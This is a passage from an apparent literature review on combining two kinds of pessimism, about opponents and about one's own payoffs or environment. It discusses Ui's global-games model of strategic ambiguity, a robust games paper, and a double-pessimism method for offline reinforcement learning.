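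When a program that has learned from records starts learning from its own trials, its performance often drops at first. Kim and Oh report that starting from their method's conservative estimates avoids this drop. However, they tested a single agent, with no opponent watching it become less cautious.

### Published models with both

Game theorists have mostly studied the two pessimisms separately. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty about opponents from uncertainty about one's own payoffs and deals with players who prepare for the worst payoffs. Lanzetti and colleagues point out that preparing for the worst payoffs doesn't protect a player against opponents who depart from equilibrium.

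*Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2023) comes closest to combining the two kinds of pessimism. In one example, many people decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and not investing pays 0. The project succeeds only if conditions are good and more than two thirds of the people invest. Each person gets a private signal about the conditions but doesn't know how reliable the signals are, and plans for the worst.

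Nobody invests, because people don't know how reliable their signals are and each fears the worst case. Someone with a bad signal is pessimistic about the project, fearing that the signal is perfectly reliable and conditions are therefore certainly bad. Someone with a good signal is pessimistic about other people, fearing that signals are worthless, in which case half of the others have bad signals and won't invest.

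Ui shows more generally that this kind of doubt leads people towards an action whose payoff is constant. Doubt about their information makes speculators less likely to attack a currency, because staying out is safe, but it makes lenders more likely to cause a debt crisis, because refusing to renew a loan is safe. In the conflict game, hawk has a constant payoff if m is 0, and dove has one if d is 0. These are extreme versions of the stag hunt and chicken, and in each the doubt Ui describes favours the same action as suspicion does. But both pessimisms in Ui's model come from one doubt, so they can't vary independently as b and e do.

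*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) combines two layers of caution in offline learning. Its method takes every model of the environment that fits the data reasonably well, allows each one to change for the worse by a set amount, and plans for the worst result. The uncertainty about which model is right shrinks as data accumulate, while the allowance for change stays fixed at the level the designer chose, much like b and e in the last table. The paper extends the method to games with several players, but the allowance covers changes in the environment, not hostility from the other players. Protection against a neighbour's intentions would require a third layer.
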